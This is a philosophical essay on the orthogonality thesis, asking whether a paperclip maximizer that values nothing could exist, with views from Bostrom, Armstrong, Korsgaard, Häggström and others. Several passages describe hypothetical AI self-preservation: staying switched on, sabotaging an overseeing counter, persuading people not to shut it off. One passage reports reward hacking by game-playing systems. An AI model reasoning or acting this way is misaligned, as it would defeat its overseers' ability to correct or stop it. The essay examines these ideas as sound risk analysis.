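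## Whether an agent we cannot understand as valuing could still exist

Even if nothing can want or value paperclips for their own sake, it seems that a machine could still cover the Earth with them. Anyone who denies that the machine wants paperclips then needs another explanation of why it keeps making them. If there is one, the objection from intelligibility only shows that we shouldn't describe the machine as wanting or valuing paperclips. But if planning itself depends on seeing something worth planning for, the objection also implies that the machine couldn't exist.

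### Bostrom's defences

Bostrom expected resistance from philosophers who tie good reasoning to good ends. He first replied that the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, not rationality, so he took no position on whether Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. He added that even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is motivated to act on them, a machine might plan impeccably but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. He preferred a narrow notion of intelligence because it is the most useful for predicting what a system will do, and a system that fails every normative test may still be very powerful.

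His second defence is that the thesis does not depend on the Humean theory of motivation. If Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate, then no amount of knowledge could force a new goal on a machine. But Bostrom described three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate:

- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override those beliefs.
- An agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.
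- Someone might build a system, or "optimization process", so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

The first two do not help against the objection from intelligibility because, unlike the third, they assume that the machine wants something. The first credits it with a desire for paperclips, which it cannot have according to the objection. The second keeps the machine from losing its goal as it gains knowledge, but according to the objection it never had a goal.

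Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1*, said little about the third, except that he found it hard to imagine an AI with no functional analogue of a belief or desire, partly because it is unclear what would count as such an analogue. A maximizer's stored estimate of the price of wire guides what it buys, so the estimate looks a good deal like a belief. But the defence needs only that some state can direct the machine's planning, as a desire would, without being a desire. Smithies and Weiss say this about creatures that have no feelings.

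In his earlier post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, Danaher complained that Bostrom dismissed richer notions of rationality too quickly. Many philosophers assess people's goals as well as how skilfully they pursue them. As *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* explains, they might call someone irrational for wanting above all to count the world's blades of grass, whereas an economist would ask only whether his preferences were properly ordered. Yudkowsky thinks the choice of notion makes no practical difference, because a machine that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, is just as powerful if we refuse to call it intelligent.

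That is a good reply to someone who merely prefers a different definition. Danaher's complaint would be more serious if planning well required the richer kind of rationality, because no definition could then separate the two.

### The thesis without mental vocabulary

We can restate the orthogonality thesis without crediting the machine with any attitudes:

*For more or less any outcome, and more or less any level of skill at forecasting and planning, there could be a system with that skill that selects its behaviour by how much of the outcome the behaviour is likely to produce.*

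We already say that weather models forecast and route finders plan without supposing that these systems have minds, though the words "forecasting" and "planning" may still sound mental.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a version of the thesis with an even simpler, informal notion of a goal. An agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. This definition alone is too broad. It would give a marble the goal of reaching the bottom of a bowl, because the marble ends up there wherever it is dropped, and a paperclip factory the goal of giving off waste heat, because it always does. The restated thesis excludes both, because the marble doesn't choose its behaviour by forecasting and the factory doesn't choose its behaviour by how much heat it will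 produce. The maximizer would give off less heat if that let it make more paperclips.

The restated thesis keeps the distinction between final and instrumental goals. The maximizer will stop buying wire if wire no longer leads to paperclips, but it will make paperclips even if they lead to nothing else. The thesis also keeps what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in existence. A maximizer makes no more paperclips once it is switched off, so its planning will favour staying on, whether or not it sees anything good in paperclips.

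If we stop describing the maximizer as valuing things, we can no longer say that it disagrees with us about what matters. Yudkowsky thinks this is an advantage, because imagining it with a rival system of values tempts us to ask why such an intelligent machine can't see that ours is better justified. He suggests thinking of it as made entirely of the factual questions it has to answer. When it takes a person apart for her atoms, it never considers what her life is worth, so its behaviour is no evidence of what lives are worth.

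The restated thesis may cover slightly fewer goals than the original. Yudkowsky already makes an exception for goals that specify how an agent must think, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing them. If the machine cannot value anything, it might plan to become an agent that loves paperclips and never succeed.

### Whether planning requires an end worth pursuing

The discussion so far assumes that a machine can plan without seeing any point in its end. The best available reason to doubt this is Korsgaard's argument, mentioned earlier, that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless other normative principles direct us to adopt certain ends (*The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, 2008, first published in 1997).

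To illustrate Korsgaard's reasoning, suppose a woman says she is going to learn the piano but never practises. If her ends are whatever she is moved to pursue, we can't accuse her of failing to take the means to one of them, because her behaviour could equally show that learning the piano is not her end. To say she is making a mistake, we have to distinguish what she is committed to from what she is moved to do. For Korsgaard, being committed to an end involves treating it as something one has reason to pursue.

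Korsgaard was writing about people, but one could extend her argument to the maximizer:

1. To reason about means is to be guided by a requirement to take the means to one's ends.
2. Nothing can be guided by that requirement unless it regards its end as worth pursuing.
3. The maximizer regards nothing as worth pursuing.
4. So the maximizer does not reason about means.

Bostrom defined intelligence partly as skill at means-end reasoning, so the maximizer would not be intelligent in his sense. The orthogonality thesis would then be false for the goal of making paperclips, and changing our vocabulary would not make it true.

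Premise (2) is controversial even for people. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees that rational agents have a capacity for choice that the belief-desire model leaves out, but questions whether choosing must involve normative endorsement, as Korsgaard holds. A smoker who is trying to quit seems to be a counterexample. He may carefully plan a trip to buy cigarettes, and be annoyed with himself for forgetting his wallet, while thinking that the trip is a bad idea. A Kantian could answer that he still sees something good in the trip, namely the pleasure of smoking. The maximizer has nothing like that, so the smoker example doesn't settle the matter.

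Premise (1) is the weak point. Working out which means would achieve an end is different from being required to take them. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, which defends Kant's own account, treats how to achieve something as a theoretical question, about what is the case. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, describes Hume as holding that the only genuine practical reason is theoretical reason in the service of desire, as when we calculate means to ends. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* objects that Korsgaard's reading of Kant confuses the norms of instrumental reasoning with those of moral reasoning, because she traces both to self-legislating agency.

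The maximizer needs only the theoretical part and a mechanism that acts on the result. When it chose between two machines, it had to work out that the second would make more paperclips on average, and then something had to start that machine. Neither step involves obeying a requirement. A navigation program can likewise find the shortest route to the airport without being obliged to go there.

A Kantian may say that neither the navigation program nor the maximizer really reasons. If so, "reasoning" is another word that doesn't apply to the maximizer, but the machine still makes paperclips. To show that the machine is impossible, the Kantian has to find something it could not do without a norm.

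Correcting its own mistakes is the best candidate for an ability that the maximizer might lack without commitments. We needed the idea of a commitment to explain why the woman who never practised was making a mistake, and the maximizer has no commitments. But suppose it orders wire and then leaves the second machine switched off. A monitoring process could compare how many paperclips to expect with the machine on and off, and then switch it on. This would correct the fault whether or not leaving the machine off was a failure by the maximizer's own standards. We also don't need its standards to measure its skill, because we can count the paperclips.

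### Building a maximizer from parts

Armstrong argues for the thesis mainly by describing how to construct agents with arbitrary goals. He begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that can maximize any reward signal better than any other agent, up to a finite constant. But AIXI cannot be computed. He therefore imagines a super-agent with similar powers that tries to design an AI for our world that would accomplish the super-agent's goal. The super-agent could not exist, but if it would succeed, the AI it designed could exist.

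According to Armstrong, someone who thinks that no efficient agent could have a certain goal, G, must also think that a human society determined to build such an agent would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. She must think that no evolutionary pressure or training could produce one either. She must even think that a well-resourced society highly motivated to achieve G could not do so, since the society itself can be thought of as an algorithm. Armstrong finds this last claim especially hard to square with what we know about people.

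A defender of the objection from intelligibility can resist some of this. If powerful beings threatened to destroy us unless we covered the Moon in paperclips, we would probably manage it, but we would do it to stay alive, so paperclips would not be our final goal. AIXI is not quite a paperclip maximizer either, because it pursues its reward signal. Yudkowsky points out that even AIXI-tl, a computable variant, can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, like the machine that cared only about its counter.

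Another of Armstrong's constructions is harder to dismiss. Someone held at gunpoint will try very hard to do exactly what the gunman wants, and the threat doesn't change the victim's intelligence. Armstrong suggests building an AI with two parts that play these roles. One part plans, and cares above all about its own survival. The other measures progress toward the goal and punishes or erases the planner if there isn't enough. This second part doesn't have to be very intelligent, and if the goal is paperclips, it could be little more than a program that counts them and can delete the planner.

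We can easily understand the planner, because it wants to survive, and we don't have to understand the counter, since nobody thinks a counter wants anything. Yet the whole system makes as many paperclips as it can, even though no part of it sees anything good in them. A practical flaw in this arrangement is that the planner might do better to sabotage the counter.

Armstrong's example of an Oracle avoids this. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if someone adopted a certain policy. Armstrong proposes attaching one to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the Oracle about its options and choose the best. This seems to assume that something can already have the goal G. But if G is making paperclips, the AI attached to the Oracle could be much simpler. Suppose the Oracle forecasts that three plans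 would produce 900, 1,000 and 1,200 paperclips. A routine that sorts numbers can choose the third, and robots can carry it out. We can then repeat the process with new plans.

The sorting routine takes in the forecasts and outputs the plan with the highest number, which the robots then follow. We can therefore explain why the machine keeps making paperclips without saying that it wants them. We explain why a thermostat keeps a room warm in much the same way, although the thermostat doesn't need forecasts.

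A good Oracle would need to decide which experiments to run and which questions deserve its computing power. Yudkowsky acknowledges that such decisions seem to need some way of ranking the options, so a critic might doubt that anything could be a good Oracle without caring about something. But the machine can rank the options by how many paperclips they would lead to. It should study metallurgy if better forecasts about steel would lead to more paperclips than the resources used for the study could otherwise have produced.

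Another possible response, which Dennett's test supports, is that the assembled machine really does want paperclips, even though none of its parts do. If so, the objection from intelligibility was wrong about wanting. If not, we have a machine that maximizes paperclips without wanting them. Either way, the machine could exist. (Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved that human beings could build an agent with any given goal, only that his arguments make this more likely.)

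### Whether the paying aliens beg the question

Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay us for every paperclip we make, and uses the example to argue that the goal causes no special difficulty for an intelligent agent. He describes a weak form of the orthogonality thesis, that some possible agent makes paperclips without being paid, since making them is a tractable problem. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, and can be at least as good at making paperclips as we would be if the aliens paid us enough. The strong form would be false if the unpaid agent needed some mental defect to keep it from noticing how pointless paperclips are.

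But paid workers can answer "What for?" by citing the money, an answer the unpaid agent lacks. So the example begs the question if it is meant to show that someone could *want* to make paperclips without being paid.

The argument does not beg the question if it is meant only to show that a machine could *plan* to make paperclips without being paid. The money makes the work intelligible and keeps people doing it, but the planning is about ore, wire and factories, and would be the same without the money. Suppose a company accepts the aliens' offer and uses software to plan production. The software has no information about the aliens or the money. It ranks plans by how many paperclips they would produce and sends orders to automated factories. If the aliens left one night and everyone at the company died, the software would send the same orders the next morning as it would have otherwise.

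While the company's employees were alive, they could have said what the paperclips were for. A defender of the objection might say that the software's work still has the purpose they gave it, as a clock in an abandoned house is still for telling the time. That seems reasonable, but the purpose doesn't affect how the software plans. Identical software that came about by accident would have sent the same orders without having any purpose to inherit.

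People also want money for what they can do with it, so no payment would persuade them to turn themselves into paperclips. The maximizer has no such limit. But the claim is only about planning, and people could still work out how to do it, just as military planners work out how to fight wars they hope will never happen.

Yudkowsky raises the problem that if we can give a planner any goal, it may seem that we could also give it any belief, so that a brilliant engineer could think that 2 + 2 = 5. He replies that we can change how a machine ranks its actions without affecting how it predicts the behaviour of quarks, but there is no clear reason to think we could isolate a false belief about arithmetic in the same way. An Anscombean might find a machine that can't add as hard to understand as one that wants only paperclips, but only the machine that can't add will order the wrong amount of wire.

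### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think defenders of the orthogonality thesis separate planning from judging ends only when it suits them. They say the standard argument that AI could lead to human extinction has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first requires general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. The second is true of instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to achieve a given goal but does not reflect on the goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

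Müller and Cannon also doubt that instrumental intelligence alone would be dangerous enough. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to step outside the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. People step outside games easily, as when an adult playing chess with a small child decides that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and lets the child win. They ask why a machine that could think about being turned off would not also ask whether winning matters.

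Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Writers on AI risk expect it to realize that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first two thoughts but not the third. If they are right, a machine that could not understand anything as worthwhile might lack the general intelligence it needed to take over the world.

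Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental. A superintelligent maximizer could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, but it would need a criterion for "better". Its current goal supplies one, the number of paperclips, and by that criterion the maximizer should nearly always keep its goal.

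He also points out that "accessible" is ambiguous. It can mean that the machine can consider whether a claim is true, or that it can conclude that the claim is true. A superintelligence could consider any claim that we can, but its greater intelligence would make it less likely to accept false ones, such as that the Moon is made of green cheese. Häggström thinks that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is false from the Go program's perspective, because negative utility for that program just means winning fewer games, and by hypothesis killing all humans would not change how many it wins.

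This account of what the sentence means is unconvincing. When Müller and Cannon say that killing people has negative utility, they are not talking about Go, and a program that thought they were would have misunderstood them. But Häggström also considers spelling the claim out, for example as saying that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. The program could agree with that and still have no reason to care. This reply is better, and it is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

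Writers on AI risk also have a reason to draw the line where they do. Müller and Cannon are right that noticing what is relevant is a large part of intelligence, but things are relevant only to some question or goal. The power supply is relevant because it affects how many games the program will win, but whether winning matters is irrelevant because the answer won't change that number. The program would have grounds to think about whether winning matters only in special cases, such as when it needed to discuss the question to persuade someone to leave it switched on.

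Häggström admits that three claims would together defeat his argument: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who discovers them must act on them. If all three are true, the maximizer will probably give up paperclips. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, a forum post, similarly argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph of goals and intelligence.

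The Tall Order also exposes a weakness in Häggström's reply to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a superintelligent maximizer couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He concedes that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal of making paperclips is possible. But the Tall Order is part of the motivating-belief objection, not the objection from intelligibility.

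Dung answers Müller and Cannon by distinguishing being able to reason about morality from being motivated by it. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone else without being motivated to act on their conclusions. One objection is that people sometimes reflect on their final goals and change them. Dung suggests that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. He also thinks AI systems may differ from us. In standard reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward function, and the system learns to get as much reward as it can. The reward function seems to determine the system's goals, and nothing the system learns changes the function.

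Dung notes that game-playing systems often find ways to collect reward without playing as their designers intended, such as by moving in circles indefinitely. This is about as pointless as making endless paperclips, and the systems became good at it without needing to see any point in it. But a video game is a narrow environment, so Müller and Cannon could accept the example. Dung leaves open whether engineers could use just any reward function to train the abilities that a superintelligence would need. He also discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features may depend on each other. If they do, a system that could not value anything might also be worse at planning. Finding this out would require studying how minds learn, not just thinking about what "valuing" means.

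### An Aristotelian who accepts optimizers

One can believe that human rationality is Aristotelian and still accept that a very different sort of agent is possible, as The Gradient's 2026 essay *After Orthogonality* does. It argues that rational people take part in practices, such as mathematics or friendship, that have their own standards of excellence, and that they don't have goals, in the sense of final states at which they direct everything they do. The essay borrows its idea of practices from Alasdair MacIntyre and associates its general approach with neo-Aristotelians such as Michael Thompson.

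Its slogan is "promote *x* *x*-ingly". A mathematician who wants more good mathematics promotes it by doing good mathematics, and would not consider threatening her rivals. The essay relies on Terence Tao's account of good mathematics, in which the best work belongs to a larger story and leads to more good work of many kinds. A good theorem is therefore valuable partly because of what it leads to, so the usual distinction between means and ends doesn't apply very well. The Gradient calls this way of deliberating eudaimonic rationality, after Aristotle's word for flourishing.

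Paperclips don't fit the slogan, since there is no such thing as promoting paperclips "paperclippingly". Someone could make paperclips as a craft, and her excellent work might inspire others, but she would care about making them well, whereas a maximizer would replace her at once with a faster machine. So the essay explains well why a maximizer's activity looks so unlike a human life.

The Gradient essay leaves open the possibility that maximizers could exist. It contrasts people with "Effective Altruism-style" optimizers, which evaluate outcomes separately from the actions that bring them about. It allows that these optimizers "may well be a natural type of agent", and says that agents with eudaimonic rationality are highly natural too. "Natural" here means roughly that a kind of agent is stable, coherent and easy to learn, and that training could produce it. The essay predicts that optimizers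 will have trouble keeping their goals, because parts of a system that at first serve its goal can gradually take over, as a secret police force might take over the democracy that created it. This prediction is about what happens to optimizers once they exist, so it doesn't show that they can't exist.

Other objections concern which goals training or selection would actually produce. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals, perhaps those about an agent's own sense data, can be stable in powerful AI. If so, we may never face a paperclip maximizer, but the reason will have nothing to do with whether paperclips are intelligibly good.

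### What each description allows us to do

If the machine can exist under any of these descriptions, then for some purposes it is pointless to argue about which one fits. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer, reads its source code, and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The maximizer works out which choice will lead to more paperclips, and obeys.

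To drive its hard bargain, the captor needed to know only how the maximizer would choose, not whether it valued paperclips or even wanted them. We could bargain with a maximizer in the same way, as long as it could predict whether we would keep our promises. We couldn't count on it to keep its own promises out of loyalty, because it would break them whenever that led to more paperclips.

Criticism depends more on which description is correct. We can criticize any optimizer for choosing an inefficient plan, but we can tell it that it is wrong about paperclips only if it has made a judgment about them, as Devotee did and Scorer did not. Resentment, one of Strawson's reactive attitudes, requires still more, because it makes sense only toward someone we can hold to account.

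In the table, "optimizes" means that the machine selects its behaviour by how many paperclips that behaviour is likely to produce. "Acts for a reason" is used in Boswell's full-blooded sense, in which the agent sees some specific good in what it is doing.

| Description | Prediction | Bargaining | Criticism | Resentment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizes | Yes. We can expect whatever leads to the most paperclips. | Yes, if it can predict what we will do in return. | Only of its forecasts and plans, as with a chess program. | No. |
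| Wants | Yes, from its desire and its beliefs. | Yes. We can offer it something that it wants. | Of its beliefs and of the means it chooses. | No. Cats and babies want things too. |
| Values | Yes, often including how it will feel about gains and losses. | Yes, though an agent that values several things may refuse to trade some of them. | Also of its judgment that paperclips are worthwhile, if it makes one. | Not for this alone. |
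| Acts for a reason | Yes, including how it may respond to arguments about what is good. | Yes, and we can also try to persuade it. | Also of the good that it claims to see in what it does. | Only if it can also understand what it owes us. |
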